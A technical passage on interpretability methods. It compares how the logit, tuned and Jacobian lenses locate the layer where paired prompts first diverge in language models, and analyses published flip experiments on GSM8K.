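Skipping the division by the root mean square preserves the ranking of tokens but changes their probabilities. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, with the logit for "Paris" ahead by 2 in the clean run and by 1 in the perturbed run. The JSD is 0.018 nats. If the residual vectors have a root mean square of 10, skipping the division turns the leads into 20 and 10, both runs give "Paris" nearly all the probability, and the JSD falls to about 0.00002. Skipping it can also raise the JSD. If "Paris" leads by 0.5 in one run and "Lyon" by 0.5 in the other, the JSD rises from 0.030 to 0.653, close to its maximum of 0.693. When the root mean square differs between layers, a JSD threshold applied to unnormalised readings therefore means something different at each layer.

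Leaving out the learned weights $\gamma_i$ can change the ranking of tokens. Suppose the logits of "Paris" and "Lyon" are the first and second entries of a vector that is $(3, 2)$ in the clean run and $(3, 2.5)$ in the perturbed run. "Paris" leads in both runs without the weights, but with $\gamma = (0.7, 1)$ the entries become $(2.1, 2)$ and $(2.1, 2.5)$, so "Lyon" leads in the perturbed run.

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, accidentally measured how much the normalisation weights $\gamma$ matter. An earlier version of their study of factual errors normalised the final vector twice, as Rana's first version did. Their eight models use RMSNorm, so the second normalisation only rescaled the vector and applied $\gamma$ again. The top-1 token then matched the model's own in 16% to 88% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 96% to 100% after a single normalisation.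 Rescaling doesn't change which token ranks first, so the second application of $\gamma$ must have caused the drop. After correcting the error, they withdrew their division of the models into two types of failure. Omitting $\gamma$ is a different mistake, but this result makes it risky to assume that it is harmless. If the code of Han and colleagues leaves out the normalisation, as their printed formula does, both their first divergence layers and their JSD values may be wrong.

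LayerNorm can change the ranking in two more ways. One is by subtracting the mean of the entries, which affects tokens unequally. For the vector $(2, 2, 3)$, a token whose logit is the sum of the first two entries scores 4 and beats a token whose logit is the last entry, which scores 3. After subtracting the mean of $7/3$, the scores are $-2/3$ and $2/3$, so the order is reversed. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) notes that LayerNorm equals RMSNorm when the mean is already zero.

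LayerNorm also adds the learned vector $\beta$, which gives each token a fixed bonus of $u_v \cdot \beta$. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi et al., 2023) reports that this bonus favours common words in GPT-2. Removing it from the smallest GPT-2 raised the KL divergence between the model's average prediction and the word frequencies in its training text from 0.14 to 0.83. In the largest, the divergence rose only to 0.17. The bonus is identical in both runs, so it cancels when their logits are subtracted, but it still helps determine which token has the highest logit and how much an edit must shift the logits to change the top token.

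The divisor depends on the whole vector, so a change with no direct effect on any logit can still rescale all of them. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that about a dozen of the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small's residual stream have almost no direct effect on the logits. Some neurons in the last layer add nearly all of their output to these dimensions. They thereby change the divisor, and therefore the model's confidence, while barely changing the ranking of the tokens. An edit that acts on such neurons could raise the JSD without favouring any other answer.

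### A difference the lens shows too late

Suppose a model has two layers and a residual stream of two entries. The logit of "Paris" is the first entry and the logit of "Lyon" is its negative, so the second entry has no direct effect on either. The final normalisation is RMSNorm with all weights equal to 1. Layer 2 rotates the vector a quarter-turn clockwise, from $(x, y)$ to $(y, -x)$, by adding $(y - x,\, -x - y)$.

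| After layer | Clean vector | Perturbed vector | Clean top-1 | Perturbed top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | Paris | Paris |
| 2 (output) | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | Paris | Lyon |

After layer 1, the runs differ only in the second entry. Their decoded distributions are identical, so the JSD is zero and no positive threshold would detect the difference. The first divergence layer is 2. But copying the clean vector $(1, 1)$ into the perturbed run after layer 1 makes layer 2 produce $(1, -1)$, which restores the answer "Paris". The perturbation had therefore already caused the difference that changes the answer by layer 1, and layer 2 applied the same operation in both runs.

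Such differences can occur in real models. The few dimensions that Stolfo and colleagues identified are an extreme case, because they have almost no direct effect on any token. A difference can also affect the logits but be too small to change the top-1 token until a later layer amplifies it. Lincroft and colleagues warn that information the model uses later may never appear as a top-ranked token.

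One remedy is to account for what the later layers do. The Jacobian lens (J-lens), introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, multiplies $h_\ell$ by a matrix $J_\ell$ before decoding:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

$J_\ell$ is the average linear effect of the vector at layer $\ell$ on the final vectors at the same and later positions, estimated from 1,000 prompts. In the two-layer example with a single position, $J_1$ is exactly the quarter-turn, so the J-lens would show the mismatch at layer 1. In a real model, the effect of the later layers depends on the prompt, so an average can miss how they change a particular edit.

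### A difference that later layers remove

The lens predictions can also diverge at an early layer and agree at the output. Let the vectors after layer 1 be $(1, 1)$ in the clean run and $(-1, 1)$ in the perturbed run, so that the lens gives "Paris" and "Lyon" respectively. Suppose layer 2 adds $(1 - x,\, 0)$, where $x$ is the vector's first entry. This sets the first entry to 1, so both runs end at $(1, 1)$. The first divergence layer is 1, but the outputs are the same and there is no sustained divergence layer.

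Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a component that behaves this way in a real four-layer transformer. An attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention module) in the first layer adds a vector. Six of the eight heads in the third layer then add roughly its negative, removing a median of 90.7% of it. When the researchers hid the first head's output from the later heads, 91% of it remained after the third layer's attention, compared with 12% normally, so the removal is mostly a response to what the first head added. Until it is removed, the first head's output inflates the logits of certain tokens, such as "bottom" and "Church", even on unrelated text. If an edit to the prompt changed that output, the lens could show a difference in the second layer that largely disappears in the third. They studied only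 one head in one model and did not compare edited prompts.

Some evidence suggests that late layers in larger models lower the probability of the correct answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* applied the lens to prompts on which models miscounted the letters in a word. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention heads shifted about 9% of the probability away from the correct count, and its MLP shifted a further 8%. These figures are averages over wrong answers only, so some late movement away from the correct count is expected.

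Ruscio and Thompson studied factual questions on which the correct answer's first token was not the model's top prediction. In 23% to 42% of these failures, depending on the model, that token scored higher in the middle layers than up to eight other answers of the same kind. It may still never have ranked first in the whole vocabulary, so comparing top-1 tokens could miss many of these cases.

### How the edit reaches the readout position

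If the edit comes before the readout token and leaves its position number unchanged, the token's vector is identical in both runs until attention brings in information from a position that differs. A mismatch at layer $\ell$ that isn't rounding noise therefore proves that some effect of the edit has arrived by that layer. The first divergence layer is an upper bound on the layer where the effect first arrives.

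Edits that change the number of tokens are an exception. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token embedding, so moving the readout token by one place changes its vector before the first layer. Llama models encode position inside attention instead, so the shift can have an effect from the first layer. In both cases, the runs can differ for reasons unrelated to the content of the edit.

Attention in the first layer can reach every earlier token, but it can bring over only what those tokens' vectors contain at that depth. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, an attention head in layer 3 cannot use anything that an earlier position computes in later layers. If a model needs ten layers to turn a name into facts about the person, the readout position cannot receive those facts from the name's position before layer 11. *Dissecting Recall of Factual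 Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) found that critical information about a subject reaches the last position in the upper layers. By layer 40 of GPT-2, the vector at "Iron Man" decoded to words such as "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". An edit to the name could change such a vector considerably while the readout position shows little change.

In *All for One* (2025), Mamidanna and colleagues tested how late the transfer can be. They gave Llama-3-8B sums of three numbers and, after the first 15 of its 32 layers, replaced each token's vector with an average over prompts containing the same token but different numbers elsewhere. This removed anything the token had learned about the other numbers. They then let the last token attend to the others in only the next two layers. The model still solved 99.5% of the sums that it solved normally. For products of two numbers, the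 figure was 71%, so two layers are not enough for every task. Earlier transfer is therefore unnecessary for these sums, but it may still happen in an ordinary run, where the vectors at the last token could differ well before layer 16 without the answer depending on the difference.

Information can also travel between positions indirectly. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) examined how a model carries a word's number (singular or plural) to a later position. Blocking that position's attention to the word reduced performance by only about 10%, while blocking every token's attention to the word had a much larger effect, so some of the information evidently travelled through tokens in between.

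### Why the earliest mismatch favours accidents

Taking the minimum over layers gives every layer a chance to produce a false alarm. Suppose that at each layer there is a 10% chance that the top-1 tokens differ for reasons unrelated to the answer, for instance because two function words are nearly tied. If the layers were independent, the chance of at least one such mismatch in ten layers would be

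$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65.$$

Over 32 layers, the chance of at least one accidental mismatch would be 97%. If an edit really changed the leading answer at layer 20, there would be an 86% chance of an accidental mismatch in the 19 layers before it, and the first divergence layer would be too early.

Small differences in the accident rate also shift the average first divergence layer. At 10% per layer, the first accident in a very deep network comes at layer 10 on average, and at 12% it comes between layers 8 and 9. Two groups of prompts could therefore have averages more than one layer apart even if the edits affected their answers at the same depth. The margin condition is a reason to expect unequal rates, since prompts with smaller margins have more accidents.

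Changes accumulate in the same way as a model generates text. In *Vega-Fafnir*, rounding had changed 32% of the outputs by the 64th token, which corresponds to a 0.6% chance per token. At that rate, 54% would have changed by the 128th token, and the measured share was 60% of 150 prompts.

Real layers are correlated because each layer adds to the vector it receives, and a near-tie at one layer often persists at the next. The 65% is therefore an illustration rather than an estimate. If all ten layers always differed or agreed together, the chance of at least one mismatch would be just 10%. But correlation also makes accidental mismatches last longer. Three given layers in a row would all differ by accident once in a thousand cases if layers were independent, and more often if they were correlated. So even the sustained divergence layer can come too early. If an accidental mismatch begins at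 layer 17 and lasts until the edit changes the answer at layer 20, the sustained divergence layer is 17 instead of 20.

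## Measured errors of the logit lens at different depths

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, a study of whether open models can stand in for closed ones, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared the logit lens reading at every layer with the model's final output on 500 true-or-false questions about short passages. The median KL divergence between the two fell below 0.1 nats only in the last one to three layers of each of the five models they tested.

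Part of that distance is expected rather than an error, because the model's prediction should change as it finishes its computation. The rest is error from applying $W_U$ to vectors it wasn't trained to decode. To separate the two, researchers have looked for distortions that remain after averaging over a lot of text, and compared the logit lens with lenses that correct for the later layers.

### Bias towards certain tokens

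An unfinished prediction can be vague about each next word and still give every word in the vocabulary about the right share of probability overall. Belrose and colleagues checked whether the logit lens does this. They averaged its predictions over all positions in a large sample of text, averaged the model's final predictions in the same way, and took the KL divergence between the two averages:

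$$\mathrm{bias}_\ell = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p_L \,\|\, \bar p_\ell).$$

In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of about 4 to 5 bits at most layers (one bit is 0.693 nats). A bias of 4 bits means that, on geometric average, the lens gives the tokens the model favours about a sixteenth of the probability the model gives them. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B are only 0.0068 bits apart, although the models differ 75-fold in size.

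Belrose and colleagues conclude that the layer-by-layer readings cannot be treated as a belief that the model updates on new evidence. An observer should not be able to predict which way a rational agent's beliefs will move. If the lens always assigns too little probability to "the" at layer 10, then the rise of "the" between layer 10 and the output is predictable and carries no information about the prompt.

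The same bias affects the clean and perturbed runs, so it can't make identical vectors give different predictions, but it does change the margins between tokens. The measured first divergence layer is too late if the bias puts one token far ahead in both runs, and too early if it brings two irrelevant tokens close to a tie. Comparing only the candidate answers excludes the irrelevant tokens but doesn't remove any bias between the candidates.

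### Input tokens and changing coordinates

Belrose and colleagues tested the logit lens on BLOOM, a multilingual model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half of the layers, the top-1 token was often the input token at that position instead of a plausible next word.

When the lens returns the input token in early layers, it can misplace the first divergence between paired prompts. If both prompts end in "Answer:" and the lens returns ":" for the first half of the network, it will show no mismatch in those layers, however much the vectors differ. If the edit changes the token at the readout position, the lens will instead show a mismatch at layer 1 simply because the inputs differ. Counting the layers where the top-1 token equals the input token shows whether this is happening.

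Chlenski and colleagues found a related effect at layer 0, where the logit lens already favoured "true" or "false" before any computation. The size of this bias depended on the embedding of the marker that opens the model's turn. They advise treating this reading as a baseline for the model's vocabulary rather than as a prediction about the question.

The input token can remain the top prediction in early layers because these layers don't necessarily store information in a form that $W_U$ can decode. Belrose and colleagues measured how this form changes by computing the covariance matrix of the residual vectors at each layer, which records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. In Pythia 12B, two entries with extremely high variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the matrix from that layer on. Even with those two removed, the matrices differ steadily more as the distance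 between layers grows. The covariance at the final layer often differs sharply from that of the layers before it.

The outlier entries can inflate the divisor in the final normalisation, which shrinks every logit difference that comes from the other entries. The JSD between the runs then falls, and it rises again if a later layer removes the outliers, even if the edit's effect has not changed. The sharp change at the end makes a first divergence at the last layer suspect, because the two runs may have differed many layers earlier in a form that $W_U$ could not decode until the last layer converted it.

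In 2021, nostalgebraist proposed a partial remedy for the GPT-Neo models, on which the logit lens had failed. It runs the intermediate vector through the model's last layer before decoding:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell + f_L(h_\ell))\big).$$

Belrose and colleagues found that it only partly helped. When they decoded a passage with GPT-Neo-2.7B, the readings made no sense before layer 21.

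### The tuned lens

Their own solution, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ translates the layer's vectors into the form used at the final layer. The vector $b_\ell$ replaces the average contribution of the later layers, which the logit lens sets to zero. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, to minimise the average of

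$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_L \,\|\, p_\ell)$$

over ordinary text. The target is the model's own output and not the true next word, so the lens gains nothing by extracting knowledge that the model does not use in its prediction. $A_\ell$ starts as the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ presumably at zero, which makes the untrained tuned lens equal to the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps with 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million tokens in all.

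The tuned lens had a much lower bias than the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B, and its predictions were closer to the actual text at every depth in the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B. A tuned lens can often be reused on a model that was trained further from the original. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from LLaMA, as a lens trained on Vicuna itself. With the LLaMA lens, the KL divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher on ordinary text and not significantly different on conversations. Belrose and colleagues also used tuned-lens readings to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a model's input.

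The tuned lens is less suited to finding the first divergence layer because it was trained to match the model's final output, and it can do so in ways that hide a difference between the runs or show it too early.

In early layers, the logit lens mostly predicts common words. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Wikipedia text. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-1 tokens were among the ten most frequent tokens in the language, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Later layers replaced around 80% of these early predictions. Gupta and colleagues argue that the model itself predicts common words while it lacks context, and they support this with ablations of the tuned lens.

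*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Anthropic study that introduced the Jacobian lens, suggests another explanation. It found that in about the first third of the network, $A_\ell$ was effectively the identity matrix, and almost all of the difference between the tuned and logit lenses came from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every prompt. Removing $b_\ell$ brought the KL divergence between the two lenses close to zero. A constant that favours common words would produce the pattern Gupta and colleagues saw, whether or not the model was making a guess. However, the two studies used different models, so the explanation may not carry over to Pythia.

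The tuned lens's constant $b_\ell$ reduces the number of mismatches between paired prompts. Suppose "of" leads "the" by 0.2 in the clean run and trails it by 0.2 in the perturbed run, so the logit lens shows a mismatch. If $b_\ell$ raises the logit of "the" by 3, the tuned lens gives "the" in both runs. This removes many of the accidental mismatches that make the first divergence appear too early, but it would also hide a real effect of the same size.

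A related problem occurs when the model must choose from a fixed set of answers. When Gupta and colleagues gave Pythia-6.9B reviews to label as positive or negative, the tuned lens ranked "positive" first, on average, until the last layer. If an edit changed the answer from positive to negative, a top-1 comparison might therefore show no divergence until that layer. On multiple-choice questions, the top-ranked option kept changing from one middle layer to the next, so accidental mismatches between the two runs are likely.

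### Why a tuned lens may show the answer too early

Conversely, the tuned lens may reveal an answer before the model has computed it. In the Anthropic study's example, the model answers a question by first identifying Mars and then giving its colour, red. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards, with "Mars" only at lower ranks.

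*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited and whose writer was broadly persuaded by the study, explains why fitting a lens to the output has this effect. The fitted lens makes its best guess of the final vector from the current one. If the training text often leads the model from "Mars" to "red", the lens learns to translate "Mars" into "red", even when a later layer is the one that makes that inference.

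In a simplified example, $x$ is 1 if a vector contains "Mars" and 0 if it does not, and a later layer sets another entry, $y$, to 1 ("red") whenever $x$ exceeds 0.5. In the training text $x$ is always 0 or 1, so $y$ always equals $x$. A linear map fitted to these cases predicts $y = x$ and gives "red" as soon as "Mars" is present. But the slope of $y$ is zero at both $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, since a slight change in $x$ does not cross the threshold, so a lens based on slopes would show only "Mars".

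Suppose the edit replaces Mars with Neptune, which changes the answer from red to blue. If the model identifies the planet at layer 12 and its colour at layer 20, a tuned lens may show the predictions diverging at layer 12. That is a reasonable estimate of when the answer became predictable, but it is eight layers before the model computed it.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens uses slopes. The matrix that it applies before decoding is

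$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \geq t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual vector at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. Each entry of the matrix in brackets gives the change in one entry of a final vector for a tiny change in one entry of the earlier vector. Averaging is meant to keep what a direction generally makes the model say and discard what it does in one particular context. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the result is the logit lens.

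Computing the matrices requires no training, but it takes one backward pass per entry of the residual vector for each prompt. The Anthropic study used 128-token prompts, and ten were enough for the lens to beat the other two on its tests. The review's writer computed a version for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B from four prompts in about an hour on eight GPUs.

The study tested the lenses on six kinds of prompt that require an intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer, such as "Mars" above. The J-lens ranked these concepts highest on all six. Its advantage over the logit lens was modest on two, including the multi-step questions, and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last. The study also removed each lens's direction for the concept from the residual stream. On the multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction changed the output about twice as much as removing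 either of the other two, so the J-lens directions seem closer to the ones the model uses.

The score counts a concept as found if it ranks highly at any layer. It therefore doesn't measure whether the J-lens finds the concept earlier, which is what matters for a divergence layer. The evidence for that is a set of example prompts and a comparison of the lenses with one another, which divides the network roughly as follows:

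| Layers | Logit lens | Tuned lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 33 | Noise | Mostly its constant term | Noise |
| About 38 to 58 | Few intermediate concepts | Tends to show the eventual output | Intermediate concepts begin to appear |
| About 62 to 92 | Intermediate concepts begin to appear | Tends to show the eventual output | Intermediate concepts |
| Last few | The model's next token | The model's next token | The model's next token |

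In the first third of the layers, the three lenses almost never agreed on the top-1 token, so a mismatch between two runs at these depths means little under any of them.

The J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the model's next token, and through most of the network its KL divergence from the output was higher than even the logit lens's. The study presents this as a feature, because the J-lens is not meant to anticipate the output. As Barez and colleagues put it, the logit and tuned lenses mainly estimate the next token, while the J-lens describes how the current vector influences what the model says. A J-lens mismatch between the clean and perturbed runs therefore does not mean that they predict different next words. In the study, a Claude model counted to five while introspecting, and the J-lens showed words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" until the final few layers,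 although the model output only the numbers. Removing the request to introspect would probably change the J-lens readings but not the count.

### Objections to the Jacobian lens

The review reports a partial replication on Qwen 3.6 27B. The tests with multilingual prompts and typing errors succeeded, but those with poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because the model is weaker. Results on the multi-step questions were ambiguous. The review adds that a J-lens restricted to the current position is only mildly better than the logit lens on the study's own scores. Most of the measured gain comes from including later positions, which helps find concepts the model may eventually mention but doesn't help predict the next token.

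In a test on GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, the J-lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's own next token at 33 of the 34 layers examined. This agrees with the Anthropic study's finding about next tokens, so it is not really a failure to replicate. But the J-lens was also worse at predicting words up to five tokens further on, which is harder to reconcile with its purpose. GPT-2 may be unusual, since the logit lens works well on it, and both models are far smaller than those in the original study.

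*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the J-lens preferentially finds coherent features, whose effects grow over the layers and stay consistent across positions and contexts. The lens may therefore miss an edit that acts through a direction whose role changes with context, because its effect could largely average out. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total size of the Jacobians. It treats the remaining pairs as noise and proposes leaving them out.

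Slopes also describe only the effects of small changes. In the simplified case above, replacing "Mars" changes $x$ from 1 to 0 and turns off "red", but the J-lens assigns this change no effect on "red". Prompt edits are often large enough to cross such thresholds.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) decoded the changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights of Qwen3.5-4B, looking for words that would reveal a hidden behaviour. At individual layers, the J-lens typically ranked the right words higher than the logit lens did in 10 of 12 settings. It seldom helped when they combined the layers, because it also raised the same unrelated tokens at many layers. In a comparison of clean and perturbed runs, such tokens could rank first in both and hide a difference. The J++-lens, a newer version, averages separately over groups of similar vectors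 and gives less weight to the noisy ones. It improved the result in all 12 settings, but fitting it requires tasks with known intermediate answers.

### A control with dogs and cats

The clearest measurement of how the choice of lens can change the layer where a divergence appears comes from an experiment with images. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a 78-layer language model trained only on text, with each image patch becoming one token position. For a photograph of a dog on grass, the logit lens ranked "grass" above "dog" at every patch in the early layers, including the patches showing the dog, whereas the J-lens ranked "dog" higher on those patches from layer 12.

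The logit lens result could mean that the model recognises the dog only in later layers, or that the lens favours "grass" whatever the image. To distinguish these explanations, Lee and colleagues took six images of dogs and six of cats. At each layer they computed

$$\text{margin}_\ell = P(\text{"dog" beats "cat"} \mid \text{dog patch}) - P(\text{"dog" beats "cat"} \mid \text{cat patch}).$$

A lens that always ranks "dog" higher scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as one that guesses at random. The logit lens margin was weak and unstable before about layer 50, and it fell to zero near layer 25 and again at layers 41 to 43. Until about layer 45, the logit lens ranked "dog" higher for cats too. The J-lens distinguished cats from dogs starting at the first layer.

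This is close to a paired-prompt experiment, with the dog images as one condition and the cat images as the other. If we checked whether "dog" or "cat" scores higher at each layer, the logit lens would put the divergence somewhere in layers 40 to 49, while the J-lens would put it at the first layer for the same vectors. The J-lens is closer to the truth here, because the images differ from the start and a simple classifier could already separate objects from their background in the adapter's output.

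The gap is probably larger than it would be for text. The image vectors were almost at right angles to the text vectors when they entered the model, and they resembled word embeddings no more than random vectors did. Lee and colleagues also computed their Jacobians from images passed through the same adapter, which suited the J-lens to the task. The result did not hold for smaller models. In three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, the J-lens distinguished dogs from cats only weakly, and the logit lens did better in the late layers.

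The control is easy to apply to text. For the prompt about the capital of France, one could also run prompts whose correct answer is Lyon. If the lens output at layer 15 favors "Paris" on those prompts too, the same result on the original prompt is no evidence that the model has computed the answer by that layer.

### Cases where changing the lens makes little difference

Chlenski and colleagues removed one sentence at a time from their prompts and measured how much the log ratio of "true" to "false" changed at each layer. Under the logit lens, the typical change was small in the first half of the network and grew 10- to 100-fold over the last 30% of the layers. They then trained tuned lenses on separate questions of the same kind and repeated the analysis on 100 prompts. Switching lenses did not appear to affect the results significantly. They call this check exploratory because it used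 a single training run and only some of the layers.

One reason may be that they compared differences in a score instead of top-1 tokens, and constant errors largely cancel in such differences. A divergence layer based on the change in a candidate's score should therefore depend less on the lens than one based on a top-1 mismatch, though none of these studies has tested both on the same prompts.

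The J-lens doesn't always help in early layers. *U-Space* (2026), a study of where uncertainty arises in language models, compared lenses layer by layer and found strongly correlated curves, with no improvement in the early layers.

Another lens may not help if no single token captures the difference between two runs. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, the logit lens barely separated faithful from unfaithful reasoning, but a linear classifier trained on Gemma-2-9B-IT's internal vectors at layer 10 did better. It was 79.4% accurate at identifying when the model ignored an error inserted into its reasoning, 12.2 percentage points above always guessing the more common class. So when the lens shows no divergence, that is weak evidence that two runs are internally alike.

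However, the classifier had advantages over the lens, because it received vectors from three token positions and was trained on labels from another language model. Against labels from human annotators, its accuracy was 66.7%, compared with 60.6% for always guessing the same class. Part of what it detected may therefore have been specific to the language model's labels.

### Choosing a lens and reporting a second one

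The logit lens is a reasonable first choice for GPT-2 and for the later layers of most current models, because it requires no fitting and its errors are the best documented. For GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT-125M, a tuned lens works better, because the logit lens often fails to give plausible predictions. In the middle layers of large recent models, the J-lens is the best of the three for finding when intermediate concepts diverge, and the tuned lens is the best for estimating when the final output becomes predictable. None of the three lenses supports precise claims about the first third of a network.

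The lenses err in different directions, so a divergence layer is more informative when reported under two of them. Suppose the logit lens gives layer 22 of 32. If the tuned lens gives 21, the choice of lens has little effect on the result. If the tuned lens gives 13, the vectors at layer 13 already contain information that predicts the different answers, but the model may not have computed those answers yet. If the J-lens gives 13, the runs may differ in an intermediate concept, and looking at the mismatched tokens can often confirm this. In the last two cases, "between layers 13 and 22, depending on the lens" is more accurate than either number alone.

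The three lenses can agree and still share an error, because they use the same $W_U$ and final normalisation and can all miss concepts that no single token expresses. They also give the same reading at the last layer by construction, so *Silent Dissent* leaves that layer out of its comparisons.

Both runs should use the same fitted lens, preferably one fitted on text unrelated to the prompts. *Silent Dissent* used published J-lenses for its Qwen and Llama models but refitted the Gemma lens, because the published one came from the base model and the study used the instruction-tuned model. The baseline from harmless edits also needs recomputing for each lens. A lens that returns "the" at every early layer will produce few accidental mismatches, so a mismatch rate that is ordinary under the logit lens could be meaningful under such a lens.

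## Experiments with edits that leave the meaning unchanged

An edit that preserves a question's meaning also preserves its correct answer, so in a flip the change in wording has caused an error. Han and colleagues tested directly whether the first divergence layer is related to such errors. Other researchers have applied similar readouts to paraphrases, answer labels, prompt formats and misspelt words, and some find the important differences at other depths.

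### Name swaps and rephrased numbers

Han and colleagues applied their name swaps and number changes to 677 problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. They made the edits with rules and checked the results by hand. They ran three models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 32 | 28 |
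| Flip rate | 45.1% | 33.5% | 28.8% |
| Mean first divergence layer, flips | 9.1 | 13.0 | 17.2 |
| Mean first divergence layer, other pairs | 11.6 | 14.7 | 19.5 |

In all three models, rephrasing a number caused more flips than swapping names.

The flip rate for Mistral is surprisingly high. A flip requires a correct answer to the original problem, so the share of problems that flip can't exceed the share the model solves. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 solved only 39.7% of unaltered GSM8K problems. Han and colleagues used the earlier v0.2, and their prompts may have produced better answers. They may also have divided the flips by the number of original problems the model solved, instead of by all 677.

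A flip rate also differs from a loss of accuracy, because an edit can turn a wrong answer into a right one. When Zhu and colleagues added filler words such as "um" to GSM8K problems, Mistral's accuracy fell from 39.7% to 37.8% and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 69.8% to 70.9%. Many answers could have changed in each direction and still produced these small differences.

### How well the layer predicts a flip

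Pairs with a flip diverged earlier than pairs without one in every model, by 1.7 to 2.5 layers on average. But pairs without a flip diverged too, at average depths of 36% of the network in Mistral, 46% in Llama-3 and 70% in Qwen. A mismatch in the middle of the network is therefore common even when the edit causes no flip.

Han and colleagues used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) to measure how well the layer separates the two groups. Here the AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen flip diverges earlier than a randomly chosen other pair, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose three flips diverge at layers 5, 9 and 14, and three other pairs diverge at layers 8, 12 and 14. The flip diverges earlier in five of the nine possible comparisons and ties in one, so the AUC is 5.5/9, or 0.61.

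The measured values were 0.579 for Mistral, 0.540 for Llama-3 and 0.605 for Qwen. Even in Qwen, the flip diverges later than the other pair in about two in five comparisons. The Llama-3 result is barely distinguishable from chance. If the comparison used all 677 pairs, the standard error would be about 0.023, so 0.540 would be only 1.7 standard errors above 0.5.

Han and colleagues also give an effect size, the rank-biserial correlation $r$. It is the share of comparisons in which the flip diverges earlier minus the share in which it diverges later, so it should satisfy

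$$r = 2\,\mathrm{AUC} - 1.$$

For Mistral, the formula gives 0.158, which matches the printed 0.157 apart from rounding. But it gives 0.080 for Llama-3, where the printed value is 0.451, and 0.210 for Qwen, where the printed value is 0.395. Perhaps the two statistics come from different subsets of the pairs. If the printed correlations are right for the full set, the AUCs should be about 0.73 for Llama-3 and 0.70 for Qwen, and the first divergence layer would be a much better predictor than the paper's AUCs indicate. Han and colleagues planned to release their code and data once the paper was accepted, which would let others check this.

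### The Cascading Amplification Index

The first divergence layer does not reflect what happens after the first mismatch. Han and colleagues therefore introduced the Cascading Amplification Index (CAI), which measures how much the divergence between the two runs grows from layer to layer. It uses the same lens readings and requires no further model runs.

A simplified index illustrates the idea. Suppose two pairs both have their first top-1 mismatch at layer 10, and their JSDs from layer 10 to layer 13 are as follows:

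| Layer | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A, JSD in nats | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.080 |
| Pair B, JSD in nats | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.010 |

The first divergence layer is 10 for both pairs, but the average ratio of each layer's JSD to the previous layer's is 2 for pair A and 1.02 for pair B. The JSD doubles at each layer in pair A and stays about the same in pair B.

The CAI predicted flips with an AUC of 0.679 in Mistral, 0.593 in Llama-3 and 0.560 in Qwen, which is better than the first divergence layer in Mistral and Llama-3 but worse in Qwen. This ranking depends on the AUCs that disagree with the printed correlations. If the correlations are right, the first divergence layer did better than the CAI in both Llama-3 and Qwen.

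The JSD also distinguished flips from other pairs more clearly in later layers. In Mistral, the JSD for flips went from about 1.7 times to 9.9 times that for other pairs over the network. Some of this growth follows from the definition of a flip, since the two answers differ and the last logit lens readings at the answer token should therefore differ too.

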